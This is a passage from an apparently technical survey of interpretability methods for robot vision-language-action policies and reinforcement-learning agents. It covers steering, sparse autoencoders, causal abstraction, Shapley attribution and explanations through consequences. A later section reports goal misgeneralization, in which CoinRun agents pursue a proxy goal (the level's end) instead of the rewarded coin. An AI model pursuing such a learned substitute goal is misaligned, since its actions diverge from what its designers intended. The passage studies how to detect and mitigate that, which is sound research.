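Failures without any injection are better evidence. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues in which moving the objects cut $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. In their own runs of one long task, $\pi_{0.5}$ failed all 25 trials on one range of starting conditions but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 trials on the neighbouring ranges. Naming a different object in the instruction had no clear effect on the gripper's final position.

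The policy could fail with moved objects because it memorised coordinates, but it might also have trouble locating objects in unfamiliar places, or head for the right object and miss it by a centimetre. Success rates can't distinguish these explanations. Recording where the gripper goes when it fails would help, since only a memorised movement should take it to the object's old position. In one such observation, on the physical arm, the policy reached for the displaced object even without injection, which counts against the strong reading.

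Grant and colleagues doubt that visual encoding is to blame, because their probes decode the type of instruction the model received with more than 99% accuracy. That figure doesn't cover the positions of objects. They also acknowledge that their results can't distinguish absolute coordinates from coordinates relative to the scene. Distinguishing them would require moving the robot's whole surroundings together.

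### Steering a robot

An intervention early in the network leaves more of the computation to the policy. In another experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words and added a single vector at the instruction's positions in layer 2 of $\pi_{0.5}$'s backbone, so the later layers still had to turn the image into movements. The policy completed the intended task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 for the filler alone, 6 for a random vector of the same size and 139 for the real instruction. This is good evidence that $\pi_{0.5}$ uses the information in the vector to choose a goal. However, the vector came from runs in the same scene, so the experiment doesn't show that the vector would select the same goal elsewhere. Related edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T but not on OpenVLA-OFT.

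Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered the manner of a robot's movement instead of its goal. In each transformer layer, the feed-forward part adds up fixed vectors $w_i$, one per neuron, weighted by the neurons' activity $f_i$:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i.$$

Each fixed vector makes some output words or actions more likely. The researchers could therefore list the words that each neuron promotes, pick out groups related to "slow" or "up", and hold those neurons at a constant activity while the policy ran. This required no further training.

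In simulation with the VLA OpenVLA, intervening on "fast" neurons gave movements 28% larger on average than intervening on "slow" ones. The effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so in some settings there was practically no effect. The tests on a real arm used $\pi_0$-FAST, fine-tuned on demonstrations that varied in height and speed, with ten runs per intervention. The "low" neurons gave the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the slowest movements, but the results for "high" and "fast" neurons were much like those with no intervention. The speed comparison used only predicted movements, because the arm always executed the unsteered ones.

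Steering shows that a group of neurons can change the speed, but not that the policy normally uses them to set the speed. To test whether it does, one could record a slow run and a fast run, copy only these neurons' activity from one into the other, and measure how much of the difference in speed this reproduces.

### Sparse autoencoders and the damage they do

Steering needs a list of candidate features, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder looks for cleaner features by describing the activations $h$ with a list of numbers $z$, only a few of which are active at a time:

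$$z=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, and training minimizes the difference between the reconstruction $\hat h$ and $h$. Nobody knows in advance what the features mean, which was also true of the learned factors that de Haan and colleagues searched through.

Replacing a policy's activations with a close reconstruction can still make the policy fail. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran two VLAs with one layer's activations replaced in this way.

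| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Normal success | Success with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ backbone, layer 16 | 99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

OpenVLA writes each action as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 levels, so a small error can change the level chosen, and these mistakes build up over a run. $\pi_{0.5}$ outputs continuous movements and tolerates such errors better. Grant and colleagues found that an autoencoder that treats each of the 50 action positions separately lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate from 89.9% to 81.3%, while one that worked on the average of the positions lowered it to 3.3%. The averaged version still explained over 95% of the variance, but it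 lost the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

Jin and colleagues avoid this damage by keeping the original activations and adding only the change that an edit makes to the reconstruction. If $z'$ is the edited list, the new activations are $h'=h+W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z)$.

Jin and colleagues find the turning points in the gripper's path and group similar ones within each task by image, robot state and progress. They then rank features by how sharply their activity changes at those moments. When they zeroed the top features one at a time in OpenVLA's layer 31, the average success rate fell from 68.0% to 48.8%. It was 63.8% when they zeroed features chosen by average activity near the turning points, and 68.7% when they zeroed random ones.

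In $\pi_{0.5}$, by contrast, zeroing single features in the backbone lowered average success by at most 2.8 points. Zeroing a top feature in the action expert usually lowered success from 96% to almost nothing, whichever ranking had selected it. For both OpenVLA and the action expert, zeroing features chosen for particular tasks did about as much harm on other tasks. These features are probably part of general movement control, so calling one a "grasping feature" would be misleading.

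A zero effect is also hard to interpret, because another feature may carry the same information, as with the ball and the paddle in the policy $\max(b,e)$. In Grant and colleagues' tests, zeroing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model.

Scaling a feature up or down can reveal more than removing it. Jin and colleagues amplified single features by 50% in two tasks that involve lifting a bowl. Amplifying one feature raised the lift by 6.1 cm and another by 7.2 cm, and every trial still succeeded. The first feature came from the random comparison group, so the event ranking wasn't needed to find it. On a real robot told to approach red or yellow chips, suppressing features in a late layer moved the gripper away from the correct chips, but the researchers could not reliably control which colour it approached.

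Part of the difficulty may be that a standard sparse autoencoder gives each feature only one direction, while a quantity such as the gripper's position varies in several. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) groups directions into blocks that switch on and off together. In a closed-loop test, the researchers edited about two features at the noun in the instruction to redirect the policy from the named object to another. With blocks, the policy went for the substitute object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 93.3%. With ordinary sparse features, the figures were 88.3% and 75.0%. The objects and the basket were placed at random before each trial, so the policy could not have achieved these results by moving to memorised coordinates.

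### Causal abstraction

A set of successful edits does not show what the network computes as a whole. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues have developed for neural networks, compares the network with a hypothesised algorithm by making the same intervention on both.

Suppose a Pong policy sees the ball's height $b$, the opponent's paddle $e$ and its own paddle $p$. The hypothesis is that it computes $D=b-p$ and moves up if $D$ is positive and down if it is negative. Someone has also identified the units that supposedly store $D$. An interchange intervention takes two inputs, a base and a source:

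1. In the base, $b=e=0.3$ and $p=0.5$, so $D=-0.2$ and the algorithm moves down.
2. In the source, $b=0.9$, $e=0.3$ and $p=0.4$, so $D=0.5$.
3. Putting the source's $D$ into the base run makes the algorithm move up.
4. In the network, one copies the chosen units from the source run into the base run and checks whether it moves up too.

If the units store $e-p$, they carry the value −0.1 and the network moves down, so the hypothesis fails. If the opponent had tracked the ball perfectly in the source, with $e=0.9$, the network would have moved up and the hypothesis would have passed. The test therefore needs inputs that distinguish the competing hypotheses, just as tests on images do.

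Under the strict definition in *Parasite Features* (2026), the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if some set of neurons makes the two outputs agree for every pair of base and source. Other versions allow the variable to be spread over many neurons. In these versions, researchers apply a reversible map to the activations, swap part of the result, and then map it back. They usually require the map to be linear.

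Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes trivial without this requirement: under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map makes the network fit the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives roughly these assumptions: the network gives the right outputs, it is large enough to contain the algorithm, and each layer preserves nearly all the information from the previous one. The last assumption best shows why the test becomes trivial. If a layer still distinguishes every input, a powerful enough map can work out the input, compute $D$ itself, and return activations that produce the required move, so the test attributes the map's computation to the network.

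One response is to require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues object that this relies on an assumption about how networks encode information, which causal abstraction itself doesn't supply. Without that assumption, they see no principled way to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that their result depends on leaving the map completely unconstrained, and notes that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn some of the interventions involved. A trivial map can therefore exist even if researchers are unlikely to find it.

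Testing a map on new pairs of inputs catches a map that has memorised the pairs used to fit it, but not one that has learned to compute $D$. Another control, similar to the random-weights check for saliency maps, is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. If the untrained network matches the algorithm just as often, the match is not evidence about what the policy learned.

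## Attribution to task outcomes and goals

An input can have a large effect on a policy's next action and no effect on whether the task succeeds, because a policy that keeps receiving images can correct its own errors. The opposite happens when a small error grows. Suppose a task fails if the robot's error exceeds 1 cm after five steps. Hiding the overhead camera for one step, while the gripper is in free space, moves the gripper 4 cm off course, and the policy then halves the error at every step. Hiding the wrist camera for one step during a lift makes the object slip by 0.2 cm, and the slip grows by half at every step. After five steps the errors are

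$$4\times0.5^5\approx0.1\text{ cm}\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.2\times1.5^5\approx1.5\text{ cm}.$$

The overhead camera matters 20 times as much as the wrist camera when judged by the immediate error, but only losing the wrist camera makes the task fail.

Measuring an input's effect on success requires running the policy in a closed loop, so the result depends on both the policy and its environment. If the object were rougher and didn't slip, hiding the wrist camera would not reduce success, even though the policy would be the same.

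### Replacing inputs phase by phase

*IMPACT-VLA* measures how much each type of input contributes to success at each stage of a robot task. It studies the VLA OpenVLA-OFT on 30 simulated LIBERO tasks, as follows:

1. Record one successful run with all inputs intact.
2. Divide the run into phases at points where the robot's actions change. For a candidate boundary with $n_L$ steps before it and $n_R$ after it, compute for each dimension of the action
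$$C=\sqrt{\frac{n_Ln_R}{n_L+n_R}}\;\big|\bar a_{\text{before}}-\bar a_{\text{after}}\big|,$$
where the averages are in standard deviations. Values above 5 count as a change.
3. Move each boundary to the nearest moment at which the model receives new inputs. OpenVLA-OFT plans eight actions at a time, so nobody can change its inputs in between.
4. Treat each combination of a phase and an input type as one unit. The types are the third-person camera, the wrist camera, the robot's joint readings and the instruction, so a run with five phases has 20 units.
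5. Keep some units and replace the others with an average image, average joint readings or an empty instruction. Then rerun the task from the same start. The policy receives new images from wherever the robot now is, not the recorded ones.
6. Record whether the task succeeds, repeat this for 128 random orders of the units, and compute each unit's Shapley value.

In step 2, a jump of two standard deviations counts as a change with 16 steps on each side ($C\approx5.7$) but not with eight ($C=4$). For 20 units, the procedure takes 2,688 runs per task, compared with more than a million for an exact calculation.

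The dominant input changed between phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In one group of tasks, the instruction contributed strongly at first, while the wrist camera and joint readings contributed more later. This makes sense if the policy needs the instruction mainly to choose a target. But some changes may be noise, because the estimation error can be large relative to the Shapley values. The values add up to at most 1, so 20 units average at most 0.05 each, and the average error in a simulated test with known answers was up to about 0.03. Ties also make the changes less clear, since the set of top inputs changed at 92 phase boundaries, but the old and new sets shared an input at 55 of them.

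To check the rankings, the researchers replaced the top one to five units and measured how much success fell (deletion). They also kept only those units and measured how much success remained (insertion). In both tests, a higher score indicates a better ranking.

| Ranking based on | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values over all phases | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
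| Leave-one-out effect on success | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Chance | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The first method clearly beats immediate action change on both tests, which supports measuring success in a closed loop. The case for Shapley values over all phases is weaker. They have no clear advantage over the version that considers one phase at a time on either test, or over leave-one-out on deletion. Leave-one-out needs much less computation but does worse on insertion. The tests also use the same average images as the attribution, so they can't show whether the policy failed because it lacked information or because a blurry average image disrupted it. Rankings made with grey, blurred or noisy images agreed fairly well with the original ones and with each other (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.82).

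*IMPACT-VLA* also examines whether a later input can make up for losing an earlier one. Let $V(S)$ be the success rate when only the units in $S$ are intact. The interaction between an early unit $i$ and a later unit $j$ is

$$I_{ij}=\big[V(S\cup\{i,j\})-V(S\cup\{i\})\big]-\big[V(S\cup\{j\})-V(S)\big],$$

averaged over many sets $S$. A negative value means that $j$ helps more when $i$ is missing. In the 1,046 pairs with a negative value, replacing the early unit raised the later unit's contribution from 0.025 to 0.082. The paper presents this as a 3.3-fold increase, but an increase is what a negative value means, and the researchers selected the pairs for having one. Their fresh runs are better evidence. In these, 38 of the negative pairs still averaged −0.066, and 52 positive pairs averaged +0.182.

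The researchers then looked at negative pairs in which losing the early unit had pushed the gripper off its path. They counted success as recovered if the later unit raised the success rate, and by more than it did with the early unit intact. Success recovered in 81.3% of these pairs, and in 62.5% it did so without the gripper returning to the original path. So a policy can apparently finish a task by another route. The rates probably overstate how often this happens, because one extra success in 32 runs can be enough to count as recovery, and the criterion resembles the one used to select the pairs. A robot that follows the original path a little late also counts as off it.

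These results come from one model in simulation, with phases based on a single successful run per task. The phase boundaries stay at the same time steps in every rerun, so if an intervention delays the robot, the "grasping phase" may end before the robot grasps anything. Replacing a whole camera image also can't show which object in it mattered.

### Behaviour, performance and prediction

SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), the framework of Beechey and colleagues, turns the distinction between behaviour, outcomes and predictions into three calculations, with outcomes measured by the agent's performance. In each case, the agent is in a state $s$ made up of features, and only the features in a set $C$ are known:

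- For behaviour, the measured outcome is the probability of an action, averaged over the states the agent visits that match $s$ on $C$.
- For performance, the agent acts on this averaged policy whenever it is in $s$ and on its normal policy everywhere else. The measured outcome is its return.
- For prediction, the measured outcome is the value function's estimate of the return, averaged over the same matching states. The agent's behaviour stays the same.

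The road-sign vehicle example shows how the answers differ. The first sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the second points left and reads 2 miles. Each move subtracts one point and arriving adds ten. Both turns at the first junction lead to routes of equal length, but a wrong turn at the second ends the trip. The table gives the Shapley values.

| What is explained | First junction: direction, distance | Second junction: direction, distance |
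|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Return | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The prediction values at the first junction are negative because the sign there shows that the destination is still far away.

The vehicle follows only the arrows, yet distance gets as much credit as direction in every row, because SVERL normally uses conditional replacement and each distance always appears with the same arrow. If the vehicle instead guesses whenever it can't see the arrow, the values for return at the second junction become 5 for direction and 0 for distance. SVERL separates behaviour from performance, but its default version doesn't separate a cause from its correlate, as with the ball and the paddle in the toy game. Beechey and colleagues defend the default partly by arguing that neural networks rarely ignore an input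 completely, but their framework also allows interventional replacement, which is better for finding shortcuts.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* gives an example where attribution to the value function misses the features that affect performance. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that also plays perfectly always draws, so its value function predicts zero from every position. Every square therefore gets zero attribution, even when the opponent is about to complete a line. Attribution to performance correctly gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

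Performance attributions can be surprising because they describe an agent with less information than the real one. In a taxi game, knowing the destination got a negative score before the taxi had picked up its passenger, because an agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is tends to drive to the destination too early. The real agent knows both, so the score doesn't mean it would do better without knowing the destination.

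Shapley values can be calculated exactly only in small environments. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains networks to estimate them instead. One network learns how the agent would act with features hidden, a second learns the resulting return, and a third learns the Shapley values. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 53 states, all three reached a mean squared error below 0.01, though errors in one network carried over to the next. Training also converged in a version with at least $2.8\times10^{11}$ states, but the networks explained only behaviour in that version, and nobody could check their accuracy.

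Recent work on images still mostly explains actions. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) compress Atari frames into 16 learned features and compute how much each contributes to the policy's choice of action. They describe SVERL as a way to explain value functions, a use that the first SVERL paper criticised.

### The coin at the end of the level

Claiming that a policy pursues a certain goal implies something about what it would do if the environment changed. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested such a claim in CoinRun, a platform game where the only reward is for reaching a coin. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.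 Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal.

A saliency map that highlights the coin would not reveal whether the agent is seeking it. Suppose one agent seeks the coin and another always runs right, but with more confidence when it sees a coin. The table shows how strongly each agent prefers right to left, measured as the difference between the logits for those two actions.

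| Agent | Coin ahead | Coin blurred out | Coin behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Runs right | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Blurring out the coin changes the preference by 2 in both agents, so the coin is equally bright on both attribution maps. Moving the coin behind the agents makes only the first agent turn back.

Langosco and colleagues made gradient maps of the value function, not the policy. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, and they concluded that the coin might still matter somewhat. To test this, they compared the value function's output on 950 images with and without a coin. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

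Even this result didn't identify the policy's goal. The value function's output was highest when the agent was just left of the wall, which suggests that the goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin, so even a perfect explanation of one would have been wrong about the other.

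*Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study of a CoinRun agent, notes that the value function estimates the discounted probability of completing the level. In training levels the coin is always at the end, so this is also the discounted probability of reaching the end. On those levels, even a more accurate attribution to the value function can't separate the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end.

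A test that moves the coin also needs a baseline, because an agent running right can collect the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than pursuit of the coin.

### Changing and predicting goals

The obvious remedy is to vary the coin's position in training. Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing it in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Small variations aren't always enough, though. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near one corner of a maze, the agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large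 region.

Other methods depend less on the training levels. In *CoinRun*, the ACE agent continued to learn, without reward, on levels where the coins had been moved. In one situation, it went back for a coin, while the standard agent stayed stuck at the end of the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead changes the training objective. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. Suppose one CoinRun level in 1,000 has the coin somewhere other than the far right, and missing it costs 10 points. The average loss is only 0.01, so training for the highest average return can easily leave the mistake uncorrected. Training to minimise the greatest regret has to correct it, because the regret in that level is 10. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can result from approximately maximising average return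 but not from approximately minimising the greatest regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. In CoinRun, the method would still need access to some levels with the coin elsewhere, since an agent that only runs right has no regret in the others.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to use agents' training history to predict what they will pursue. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, and retrained many of them on a second object. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object,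 fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the others.

Their model explains how an early goal can outlast later training. In simplified form, each feature $k$ has a fixed salience $s_k$ and a learned weight $w_k$, and an object's value is the sum of $s_kw_k$ over its features. Training raises the weights of the goal's features in proportion to their salience until the goal's value reaches a set level, say 1. Suppose shapes have a salience of 2 and colours 1. Training on a red cross makes "cross" worth 0.8 and "red" worth 0.2. A red ring as the next goal starts at 0.2, so training adds only 0.64 for "ring" and 0.16 for "red". The agent now values crosses more than rings, although its latest training rewarded only rings. Without the training on red crosses, "ring" would have been worth 0.8.

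Brown and Young found that their agents' early preferences persisted and that a shared feature hindered the learning of a new one. A model fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two, but a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well. The experiments cover one kind of network in one kind of maze, with each agent trained only once. Brown and Young's agents also generalised more by shape than by colour, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The relative importance of shape and colour therefore probably has to be measured for each kind of agent.

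### Explanations through consequences

Some methods explain an action by what it is expected to achieve. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into named parts and train a separate Q-function $Q_c$ for each part $c$. The agent chooses the action with the highest total. To explain why it preferred action $a$ to action $a'$, one compares the parts:

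$$\Delta_c=Q_c(s,a)-Q_c(s,a').$$

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man can go left, with an expected 30 points from pellets and −5 from ghosts, or right, with 45 from pellets and −40 from ghosts. Going left earns 15 fewer points from pellets but loses 35 fewer to ghosts, so it is better by 20 points. The explanation is that the agent goes left because of the ghosts. Unlike the object maps, this comparison gives no credit to a ghost that lowers the value of both actions equally.

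For an agent that chooses actions by adding up these Q-functions, the explanation describes a real step in its decision, so a large enough change to the ghost part would change the action. But each part is named after the reward it was trained on, not what it responds to in the image. In CoinRun, all reward comes from the coin, so such an agent that had learned to run right would have only a "coin" part. The explanation would always be that the agent runs right for the coin, even when the coin is behind it. As with a concept bottleneck, one also has to change the image to see whether the part responds to the thing it is named after.

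The explanation is weaker still for an agent with a separate policy network, as in Langosco and colleagues' experiments. Splitting the agent's value function into parts would describe its predicted returns, but the policy network chooses the actions, and the permeable wall showed that the value function and policy can conflict.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) introduced action influence models, which explain an agent's actions with a causal graph of its environment. A person draws the graph, which traces the effects of each action from one variable to the next until they reach the reward. The method then learns the strength of these effects from the agent's experience. In the strategy game StarCraft II, building barracks allows the player to train more soldiers, who can destroy more enemy units. To explain why an agent built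 barracks, the method follows this chain to the reward. To explain why the agent didn't take a different action, the method estimates the effects of that action and compares them with those of the action it took.

Such an explanation can be correct about the game but wrong about the policy. One agent might build barracks in response to having few soldiers, while another follows a memorised order of construction. If both build barracks in the same state, the same graph with the same learned effects gives the same explanation for both. To tell them apart, one could give both agents plenty of soldiers and check which still builds barracks. Beechey and colleagues list action influence models and reward decomposition among methods that exploit knowledge of the environment, though reward decomposition can also describe part of the agent's own computation.

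Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people who watched agents play StarCraft II, and found that the explanations helped people predict what the agents would do. This doesn't show that the explanations correctly identified what the agents' actions depended on. A competent agent usually does what works, so people who know what works can better predict its actions, even without knowing what those actions depend on.

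Consequences help explain how a policy came to act as it does. The CoinRun agent runs right because running right led to the coin in training, and reward reinforced it. This explanation is still true after someone moves the coin, but the agent's action no longer depends on where the coin is.
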